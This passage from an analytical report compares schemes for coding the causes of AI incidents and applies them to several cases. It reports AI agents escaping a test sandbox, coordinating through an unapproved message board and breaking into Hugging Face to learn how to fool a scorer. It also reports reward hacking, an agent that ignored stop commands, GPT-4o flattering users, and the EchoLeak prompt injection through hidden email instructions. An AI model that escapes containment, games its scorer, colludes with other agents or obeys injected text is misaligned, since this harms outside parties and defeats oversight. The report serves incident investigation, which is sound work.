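The comparison favours CAST because the sketch uses facts from a finished federal investigation, which a real CAST team would have had to discover. CAST also sets no limit on how far to look, so it is bound to produce the longest list, and it does not rank the items by how much harm addressing them would prevent. The NTSB's report uses neither HFACS nor CAST codes, so thorough investigators can find organisational causes without them.

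### Organisational causes in research on AI

In 2022, Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, reanalysed the public reports on the Tempe crash. His SOTEC framework groups the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know about the system) and cultural. Unlike HFACS, it has a separate category for technology. But Macrae derived it from one crash in which nobody intended harm, so it may not suit incidents of deliberate misuse.

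Later work has used SOTEC mainly to anticipate problems. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* applies it to AI in healthcare through interviews with developers, clinicians, managers and regulators. *Applying the "SOTEC" framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* applies it to a robot swarm intended to run a public cloakroom. According to that study, earlier research on robot swarms concentrated on technical risks and tended to trace each accident to a failure in one robot or a group of robots. Neither study counts causes across actual incidents, so they cannot show how common organisational causes are.

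Published studies that code a collection of AI incidents with HFACS or CAST are hard to find, if any exist, so there is no reliable figure for what share of AI incidents have an organisational cause that HFACS could code. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. One of its examples is a 2024 study by Mylius that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arranged them in fault trees, diagrams of the events that could combine to produce a failure. Another is the framework for AI agent incidents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which borrows from the study of human error.

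### Whether HFACS coders agree

Shappell and Wiegmann wrote in 2000 that tests had repeatedly demonstrated the reliability of HFACS, but the study they cited was their own and tested an earlier version of HFACS.

Olsen and Shorrock reached a much less favourable result in 2010, in three field studies of the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS at an air traffic control unit. They compared the codes that different coders assigned, and the codes that the same coders assigned months apart. Agreement was low in all three studies, for the broad categories as well as the detailed ones. Low agreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count causes, though the studies covered one adaptation of HFACS at one unit.

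Coders of the Tempe crash could easily disagree in the same way. An organisation could settle some of these disagreements with extra rules, such as recording a violation as routine whenever supervisors had the means to detect it but seldom used them. Such rules would make that organisation's counts more consistent, but the counts would not be comparable with those of an organisation that had chosen different rules.

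Automating the coding is another possible remedy. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a small language model to assign HFACS codes to aviation accidents because they considered manual coding too slow and inconsistent. They had to add synthetic examples because some categories were much rarer than others in the accident data. A model may apply codes more consistently than a group of people, but it learns from examples that people have coded and can repeat their mistakes.

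CAST has no codes, so analysts cannot disagree over them. Two teams could still draw different control structures for the same accident, and no simple statistic like kappa would measure the difference.

### Whether the method decides the finding

In 2009, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators. They concluded that investigators tend to find what they look for, which depends on the model of accidents behind their manual, and that these findings determine what people fix.

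The Tempe crash illustrates this well. *It’s time to step it up*, an article on safety investigations in healthcare, describes several theories of accidents, each of which would highlight a different part of the evidence:

- The theory of man-made disasters looks for warnings that an organisation missed, such as the people whom operators routinely saw crossing outside crosswalks.
- Normal accident theory looks at complex connections between parts, such as the interference between Uber's radars and Volvo's.
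- High reliability theory looks for people whose duties overlap, and Uber had removed one when it took out the second operator.

All three accounts fit the facts, and an investigator who used only one could write a convincing report.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, nearly every accident involves an operator's error, a flawed management decision and a flaw in the physical design. If so, a broad method would find an organisational cause in almost every incident and, like the broad reading of specification, a code for "organisational influence" would not help an analyst tell incidents apart. Only narrower codes, such as one for the staffing decision, would help.

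The same objection applies to specification, robustness and assurance, since a coder who uses them looks for faults inside the AI system and finds those. No method avoids the problem entirely, but investigators can reduce it by reporting what they looked for and did not find. The NTSB ruled out operator fatigue, lack of training and a mechanical defect in the car. It also ruled out impairment by drugs or alcohol, but on weaker evidence, because nobody had tested the operator after the crash.

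Analysts could make the same distinction in an HFACS record by marking each category "found", "looked for and not found" or "not examined". In an ordinary record, a blank could mean either of the last two.

### What outside coders cannot see

Both methods depend on evidence that outside coders seldom have. Uber gave the NTSB its sensor data and video, police obtained the records of the operator's streaming, and investigators interviewed her, her supervisor and other operators. AI incidents rarely receive such an investigation. A coder working from news reports could record that the operator looked away from the road, but could hardly know why supervisors had not been watching the recordings, or answer CAST's question about why that seemed reasonable to them.

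The gap is smaller at the top of the control structure, because laws and government policies are public. An outside coder could have learned from Arizona's executive orders that the state required almost nothing of companies testing with a person in the car. An analyst using CAST would include that information, but HFACS has no category for it.

Companies could also prepare for investigations. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends that AI developers draw a control structure in advance, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a companion method to CAST. If an incident occurred, investigators could start from the existing diagram and list of unsafe actions. This would help the company's own investigators most, unless the company also shared the diagram with regulators or the public.

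Drawing the diagram may be harder for a general-purpose AI model than for a test car. Uber knew its routes and employed its operators, while the developer of a language model may have thousands of business customers whose staffing and supervision it cannot see. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether Leveson's approach will be as useful for AI as it has been in other fields. It also warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more likely people are to wrongly assume that a system that passes it is safe.

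## Schemes that record several layers of cause

In the Tempe crash, HFACS had no good code for the software that kept discarding the pedestrian's path, and specification, robustness and assurance had none for the decision to remove the second operator from the car. An analyst could apply both lists to every incident, but several groups have instead tried to build a single scheme that records the technical cause along with other information, such as the system's purpose, its seller's promises, or the instructions an agent had received.

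### From a system's goal to a likely cause

Pittaras and McGregor designed the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF), first published in November 2022, around the fact that an outside coder usually knows what a system was for but seldom knows why it failed. The coder labels the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, then the methods its makers used, such as a neural network, and then the technical causes of the failure, such as concept drift, in which the world changes after training but the model isn't updated.

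The coder works in six steps:

1. Read the reports and label the goal.
2. Look up earlier incidents in the AIID with the same goal, and note what methods those systems used.
3. Gather what specialists know about such systems and their usual faults.
4. Choose the likely methods.
5. Look up earlier incidents that share those methods.
6. Choose the likely failure causes.

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the steps with the mistranslated greeting. The coder used the system's goal to find two other translation incidents. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and in the other a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. The coder identified the method from news reports, because Facebook had announced its move to neural networks. The coder then settled on two failure causes, limited training data and distributional bias (roughly, a skew in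 the model's training data).

Each label includes the passage that supports it, the coder's reasoning, and a mark of "known" (near-certain) or "potential" (more likely than average). Readers can therefore check a label they doubt, which they could not do with CSET v0. The lookups carry a risk, though, because a guess about one translation incident becomes evidence about the next. Both incidents in the example involved prejudice, and the coder then attributed the greeting to bias. That label may well be right, but a coder who had started from other incidents might not have considered it.

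### How much of a GMF record is guesswork

In the first batch, coders with doctoral-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked 48.7% of their labels as known. That figure covers all three lists, and the goals are nearly always known, so it overstates how well the causes are established.

The published averages of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes per incident allow a rough correction. They imply about 49 goals, 100 methods and 155 causes, or 304 labels in all, of which 148 were known. If every goal was known, only 99 of the other 255 labels were, or 39%. Pittaras and McGregor describe methods as knowable in many cases and causes as a matter for expert analysis. If coders knew the methods more often than the causes, the known share of the causes was below 39%.

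The average of 3.78 causes also needs careful interpretation. Some incidents had several causes at once, such as a biased model whose lack of transparency prevented anyone from diagnosing the bias. In others, the coder had too little information to choose between possible causes and recorded more than one. Two "potential" labels can therefore mean that both causes contributed, or that only one did and it is unclear which. An analyst who adds up the labels will count some alternative explanations as joint causes.

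According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a workshop paper of July 2026, none of the AIID's taxonomies covers the whole database. Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Labelling an incident takes 20 to 30 minutes when the coder has to invent new labels and 3 to 5 when suitable ones exist. GMF had covered 188 incidents by September 2024. If it had covered no more by March 2026, when the database held 1,366, coding the rest with existing labels would take 59 to 98 hours.

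A bigger obstacle is that many incidents have no technical failure to label. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* acknowledges that GMF does not suit deepfakes and other harms that people cause with working systems. GMF's extra layers describe the technical side of an incident, so for these harms it has the same gap as the three categories.

When the cause of an incident is uncertain, the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy helps analysts more than the specification, robustness and assurance codes do. The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses GMF labels for its "risk checklists", which let users retrieve incidents by goal, method or failure. Someone about to launch a translation system can find a translation incident by its goal even if every cause on the record is a guess.

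### Products that could never have worked

A fault can also begin before anyone builds a model. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI too readily assume that the products work, and they classify the ways products fail. They started with more than 800 cases in AIAAC, a repository that journalism professionals helped to compile, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the seller claimed to use AI or data and a failure of the technology caused the harm. They tagged and regrouped these cases until they had ten types of failure.

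| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Conceptually impossible | Software to infer from a face whether someone is a criminal |
| Impossible task | Practically impossible | Predictive policing, because accurate data on where and when crimes happen does not exist |
| Engineering | Design | The voice-recognition tool that flagged most English tests as suspicious |
| Engineering | Implementation | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two thirds of their records |
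| Engineering | Missing safety feature | A Nest smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave |
| Deployment | Robustness | A Google search on what to do during a seizure that returned advice on what not to do |
| Deployment | Adversarial attack | Printed masks that fool face detection |
| Deployment | Unanticipated interaction | Las Vegas police, who used unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
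| Communication | Falsified or overstated capability | ScaleFactor's automated bookkeeping, which accountants mostly did by hand |
| Communication | Misrepresented capability | Amazon's sale of its Rekognition face-matching service to police |

Robustness is one of the ten types. Design failures overlap with specification, and missing safety features overlap with assurance. The first and last groups in the table match none of the three categories, and they call for different remedies. A coder who had only the three categories would probably call the criminality software a specification failure, which implies that a better objective exists. If no facial data could support the prediction, the remedy is to withdraw the product.

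The Rekognition case is a real incident similar to the mistyped threshold in the translation example. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used the service's default setting to compare members of Congress with a set of police mugshots, and the service falsely matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence. However, its promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that customers did not read. A software engineer would reasonably code this as a configuration error. Raji and colleagues code it as a communication failure, which directs attention to how Amazon sold the service. Both codes are accurate, so a scheme that allows only one cause would omit one of them.

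The English tests show how much the code depends on which layer the analyst chooses. Hoffmann used them as an example of failed human oversight. Raji and colleagues used them as an example of bad design, because the tool's makers seem to have put catching cheats ahead of protecting honest candidates. Raji and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure of this. The size of the failure is also disputed, with experts' estimates of the tool's error rate ranging from 1% to 30%.

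Raji and colleagues classify the Tempe crash under missing safety features and present their absence as its probable cause, although the NTSB had listed Uber's weak oversight only as a contributing factor. They list Idaho's formula under two types of failure, because the officials who heard appeals also felt they had no authority to question its results.

The 283 cases are at most 35% of the repository. Some of the others did not involve AI, and Raji and colleagues deliberately left out cases in which a failure in a system's surroundings caused harm through the system. They don't report whether independent coders would sort the cases the same way. The taxonomy has nevertheless reached policymakers through the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprints it to explain how general-purpose AI products fail.

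### Agents and the logs behind them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan wrote *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* for investigators who can obtain logs. They sort causes by how close they are to the harm:

- **System factors** are choices in training and design that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
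- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular task or setting, such as vague instructions, a web page with false information, or a tool that is unavailable.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible breakdowns in how the agent notices information, understands it, decides or acts. The four steps come from a method for analysing human error in nuclear power plants, and Ezell and colleagues stress that the labels do not imply a human-like mind.

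Their appendix lists 17 system factors, 12 contextual factors and 17 cognitive errors. A coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), fail to see that subscriptions need recurring bills (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer one exists (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

The scheme has a clear place for prompt edits, which are hard to code with the engineering lists. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator would code this under the system prompt, and a log of changes would show when the edit went live. The scheme has no code for how somebody could make such an edit without effective review. Ezell and colleagues drew on HFACS, but their three layers have no equivalent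 of its levels for supervision and the organisation.

They also list the evidence that bears on each layer. This table condenses their list:

| Evidence | Layers it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, records of changes | System factors |
| User's prompts, outside information the agent received, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | Contextual factors |
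| Reasoning traces (the model's written working), responses, actions, timestamps | All three |

No kind of evidence points only to cognitive errors, so an investigator has to rule out the other layers. Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong day. The user's prompt would show whether the date was ambiguous, and the tool's log would show whether the airline's site returned the wrong flight. If the date was clear, the site returned the right flight, and the reasoning trace shows the agent misreading the date, the investigator can record an error of understanding. Some doubt remains, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

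Ezell and colleagues tried the scheme on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The system factor was scaffolding that did not filter the malicious input or the harmful output, and the contextual factor was an inbox that an attacker could write to.

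The public record does not show which cognitive error Copilot made. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the difference and obeyed the commands anyway. A coder using the three categories would record "robustness" in either case, but the developer needs to know which error occurred because each needs a different correction.

Investigators inside a company can also be uncertain about causes. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI had all the training records but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

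Logs also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

The list keeps parts of the older categories. Feedback that rewards the wrong proxy is a specification failure in the narrow sense, and a goal that the model has not learned robustly belongs under robustness. But the list has no factor for people's inability to monitor or stop the agent, which is the core of assurance. For example, one agent reportedly kept trying to delete an alignment director's emails after commands to stop. An investigator could record that the agent prioritized the wrong goal, and perhaps that its scaffolding did not work as intended, but could not use this list to record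 that its owner had no reliable way to stop it.

### The causal fields on official forms

Government reporting forms reach the people who hold the logs. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in 2025, has 29 criteria and is intended as a global benchmark. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, which compares the main frameworks, a reporter records whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The reporter can also choose categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, the model or the system. The OECD's form can therefore record misuse, which CSET v0's cause field could not.

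The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The deadline is 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can seldom establish a cause that quickly, so the Commission plans to collect reports in stages.

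Early reports cover what went wrong and the likely cause. The draft *Reporting Template* (2025) has an open text box in the final report where the provider describes its evaluation of "possible root causes /causative factors". The template's closest question to an organisational cause is whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and still finds it adequate.

The European Commission's draft guidelines (2025) are meant to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible, but one form offers categories for cause and the other a blank box. The guidelines cover only high-risk systems. The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). In July 2026, *Open Problems in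 AI Incident Governance* still referred to the Commission's templates as drafts.

The paper describes causal fields from the OECD, the Commission and CSET, and none of them includes specification, robustness or assurance. CSET left the three categories out of its proposal for mandatory reporting, although it had already turned them into incident codes. A provider could write "robustness failure" in the Commission's text box, but another might describe the same fault in different words, and a regulator could not then count the two together.

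The closest official counterpart to any of the three codes is in American state law. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Both kinds of event would count as assurance failures under CSET v0. However, the laws use these categories to decide which events a company must report, so analysts still have to identify the cause of each event.

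*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also proposes its own form, in which the reporter describes the suspected factors and then ticks one or more boxes. Three boxes are for faults in the data, the model or the wider system. Others are for the setting in which the system ran, its users' conduct, the organisation around it, weak rules or governance, and outside events. The last box is for causes not yet known.

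This is the only one of these lists that puts technical, human and organisational causes side by side. Its labels are broad, however, so two companies could tick different boxes for the same mistake. The mistyped threshold could be reported as a "system issue" because a setting was wrong, "deployment context" because the model was sound, or "organisational context" because nobody checked the change. Reporters mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown, but unlike GMF coders, they can't do the same for each cause.

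### What the extra layers cost

More fields give coders more chances to disagree. Suppose two coders agree on 90% of incidents in each field, and disagreements in different fields are independent. They would produce identical records for 73% of incidents with three fields and 53% with six.

Agreement between coders is harder to define when a field accepts several answers. If two GMF coders each assign four causes to an incident and three are the same, they share three of the five causes they named, or 60%, and an analyst must decide whether that counts as agreement. GMF coders can also create labels, so one might write "limited training data" where another writes "low-resource language".

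Coders can agree closely even when a scheme has many codes. Liu and colleagues' coders agreed closely on 28 root causes for bugs in inference engines, while Olsen and Shorrock's disagreed even over the broad categories of HFACS. The bug coders had public reports with technical detail that news stories rarely contain. The quality of the evidence and how well coders have settled the definitions probably matter more than the number of codes. Neither Pittaras and McGregor nor Ezell and colleagues report an agreement figure, so nobody can yet say how closely coders agree when using either scheme.

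Pittaras and McGregor defend disagreement between coders as a sign that an incident's causes are opaque. This is true of some incidents, but coders also disagree when a label is badly defined, as specification is, and a count of mismatches doesn't distinguish the two cases. Reviewers can use GMF's written comments to tell them apart, provided that coders take the time to write them.

Open lists also weaken comparisons over time. If a coder creates a label for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) in 2023, incidents from earlier years will lack it until somebody codes them again, so the problem will seem new. Fixed lists go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that coders using a list of methods from before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

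The most predictable problem is that coders will leave fields blank, since they already skip some of the AIID's optional ones. Some fields can never be filled in because companies lost the logs or never kept them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* adds that long incidents are hard to code at all. In the Netherlands, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who received childcare benefits, and it is unclear when its faulty parts came into use. An investigator might have to code several versions of such a system separately.

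Much of this burden comes from asking one person to fill in every layer. Someone working from news reports can record the goal and the harm, the company has the logs and settings, and a regulator can compel the company to explain who approved a change. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases allow incidents to be compared across companies but lack the logs, which companies hold and analyse privately. Governments could in principle require logs from every company, so that incidents could be compared using them. They would need staff able to analyse the evidence and rules on what to publish, because otherwise engineers at other companies would never see the most complete records.

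## Four documented incidents coded under each scheme

After a serious incident, a company sometimes publishes what it found in its own logs and settings. An outside coder can then use some of the evidence that inside investigators have, and can set each cause code beside the change that the company made. Developers or independent investigators have published such accounts of four incidents:

- In August and September 2025, three server faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models.
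- In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users.
- In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The software codes are the five causes that Chen and colleagues found at Microsoft. The organisational codes are HFACS categories, applied to engineers instead of aircrew. Specification here means only a wrong objective, because its broad meaning would apply to all four incidents.

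### Anthropic's server faults

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three overlapping faults caused the poor answers that users began to report in early August.

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Engineers fixed the fault by correcting the routing logic, so its code under the software scheme is "code bug". An analyst who records one cause per incident would leave out the traffic change, which raised the share of misrouted requests up to twentyfold.

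The second fault was a configuration error that engineers deployed to one type of server on 25 August. It occasionally made a model produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the change and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A patch for a related problem had hidden it since December 2024. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word, believed this had solved the related problem, and removed the patch. A shortcut for finding the most likely words then sometimes returned completely wrong results. The software cause code is again "code bug", although the bug was in another team's software. Anthropic withdrew the rewritten code and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

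Specification, robustness and assurance add nothing here, because no objective was wrong, the users' questions were ordinary, and staff could correct each fault once they had found it. A coder who saw only the Thai characters might still have recorded a robustness failure, as they might for gibberish produced by a faulty processor. If robustness also covered failures in a system's surroundings, coders could label all three faults, but the label would add no information.

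An organisational code is more informative. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The HFACS category for the testing failure is "operational process", and the matching fix was to run quality tests continuously on the live service. Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to users' conversations, also slowed the diagnosis. These rules would also be coded as "operational process", although the company plans to keep them and improve its tests.

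The evidence for choosing any of these codes arrived late. Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) announced on 12 September that the company had found the root causes and would publish a post-mortem, which followed five days later. A coder who finished coding the incident before the post-mortem would probably have known little more than the symptoms.

### Grok's prompt

According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody changed Grok's system prompt on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to direct the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change broke company policy and bypassed its review of prompt edits.

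"Configuration" is the best software code for this edit. "Prompting bug", from Islam and colleagues' scheme for agents, fits less well because the person who wrote the instruction may have got exactly what they wanted.

Specification is doubtful for a similar reason. xAI needed to prevent one person from changing the prompt on their own, not to rethink what its chatbot was for. A coder could still argue for specification, because the prompt departed from what xAI wanted and so the design had departed from the ideal.

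The model may also have gone further than its instructions. Grok raised South Africa even when people asked about business software. Either the edit told it to do so, or the model applied a narrower instruction to every conversation, which would be a fault in the model as well. The wording of the edit would show which happened, but xAI did not disclose it. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that the company did not explain how somebody without authorisation could change the prompt or why nobody noticed at first. In a reply to a user, Grok attributed the edit to a "rogue employee". That reply is not evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of who edited its prompt.

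An HFACS analyst would code the edit as an exceptional violation if nobody in authority condoned it. "Failure to correct a known problem" could also apply, because xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February too, according to The Decoder (2025). Grok had briefly censored certain sources that time (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

The fixes match the organisational codes. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, promised checks to stop staff from editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers its automated systems missed. The monitoring team partly supports an assurance code, since users had spotted the problem.

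Two months later, xAI edited its prompts to address two faults in a new version, Grok 4. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), when users asked for the model's surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, might have said. A database with a single code for "prompt" would group this incident with the one in May, even though a prompt edit caused the May incident and was the remedy here.

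### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update of 25 April 2025 added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

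Specification is a good code for this cause, even in the narrow sense. OpenAI wanted answers that served people, but its rewards gave more credit than before to answers that pleased them, and the model learned to give those. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of the general pattern, in which a model exploits quirks in its human evaluators to make a response look better without improving it. An analyst who sees this code would know to look first at the mix of reward signals.

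The software list has no suitable code. An analyst who had to choose one might pick "configuration", because staff set the weights of the reward signals. The analyst would then look for a mistyped value, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe one.

The specification code does not explain why OpenAI released the update. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a small user trial, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later described this as the wrong call. The closest HFACS code is "operational process", since the launch procedure had no test for flattery and no rule that let the testers' doubts block a release.

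OpenAI's first steps were mitigations, which end the immediate harm whether or not they remove its cause. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could take both steps without knowing why the model had become overly flattering.

OpenAI announced its corrective actions in two posts. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and refine its training to steer the model away from flattery. Willison (2025) called that post relatively thin and likened the later, fuller one to a good post-mortem of an outage. The improvements listed in the later post are almost all about testing, approval and communication. OpenAI would add tests for flattery, let problems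 with a model's behaviour block a launch, and sometimes offer volunteers an early trial. The specification code covers the remedies in the earlier post and "operational process" covers those in the later one, so an analyst who used only one of these codes would miss the other set of remedies.

The technical cause is less certain than the organisational one. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post describes retraining the model without the new signal as a test.

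### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, and it had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exchanged messages through an internal service, reached the internet, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

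The software cause code is "code bug", because previously unknown flaws in supporting software let the agents escape the test environment. Without these flaws, they could not have reached Hugging Face.

The containment fault does not explain why the agents attempted the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. OpenAI found others that refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". These agents had the same opportunity, so the containment fault cannot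 explain why some joined and others refused.

The investigators also disagree somewhat about what the agents were looking for. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI likewise calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. METR found that the attack was aimed more at learning how the automated scorer worked than at finding answers. Many agents had already worked out the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped records of other runs of the test would show them how to fool it.

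The two explanations lead to different fixes. If the agents had wanted only the answers, OpenAI could protect its next test by keeping the answers out of reach. But agents that want to fool a scorer have a reason to continue after they have the answers. A stricter scorer would not have stopped them either, because they already believed that the scorer checked their method. It did not, so they gained no score by breaking into another company. Adding the check would only have made the scorer work as they believed it did.

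OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns, and the three categories divide them reasonably well. The first, cheating for reward, is a specification failure. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a high reward. The second, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, is also a specification failure if training rewards success and gives too little credit for stopping. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

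The other two patterns are closer to robustness failures. OpenAI thinks agents learned to communicate through unapproved channels by generalising from training in which cooperation through an approved tool was useful. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the message board put the models in situations that were not typical of their training. The agents also adopted goals from one another. One reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

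Assurance also fits, because OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The organisational causes began weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders responsible did not understand that agents were communicating with one another or why this mattered. An HFACS analyst could code the June advice as a decision error and the lack of a clear route for warnings as "operational process".

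Outside readers of the same company report gave most weight to these causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings the company had failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stressed gaps in monitoring and governance. A single-cause database entry based on either article would probably differ from one based on METR's findings about the agents' reasoning.

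### The codes beside the fixes

The table gives the codes for each incident, with Anthropic's three faults in separate rows.

| Incident | Specification, robustness or assurance | Software code | Organisational code | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | None | Code bug | Operational process | Corrected routing; continuous tests on the live service |
| Claude: stray characters | None | Configuration | Operational process | Reversed the change; test for unexpected characters |
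| Claude: compiler fault | None | Code bug | Decision error, for removing the patch | Withdrew the new code; exact calculation in place of the shortcut |
| Grok: prompt edit | Assurance, arguably | Configuration | Exceptional violation; failure to correct a known problem | Stricter review of edits; published prompts; monitoring team |
| GPT-4o: flattery | Specification | None | Operational process | Restored the old version; new use of feedback; tests for flattery; behaviour can block a launch |
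| Hugging Face break-in | All three | Code bug | Decision error; operational process | Stronger isolation; wider monitoring; new training; rules for escalation |

The software codes lead to a repair in every row except GPT-4o's. The three categories clearly help in two rows, GPT-4o and Hugging Face, where they identify something the software list has no code for. Organisational codes apply to every incident, but "operational process" appears so often that it does little to distinguish them.

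OpenAI's plan after the break-in has four parts: security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Security corresponds to the software code, monitoring to assurance, alignment to specification and robustness, and incident response to the organisational code. No single list in the table has codes for all four parts.

### Why the aims of capable agents need a code

OpenAI's first repair suggests why a software cause code is not enough for an incident involving an agent. On 5 and 6 July, the company treated the outage as a security matter, closing the known route, revoking the agents' credentials and rebuilding the affected service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had internet access and a new message board. Unlike Anthropic's misrouted requests, which did not reach the wrong server by another route after engineers corrected the routing, an agent that is still pursuing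 its goal may try another route. A record that names only the closed route is therefore a poor guide to what will happen next.

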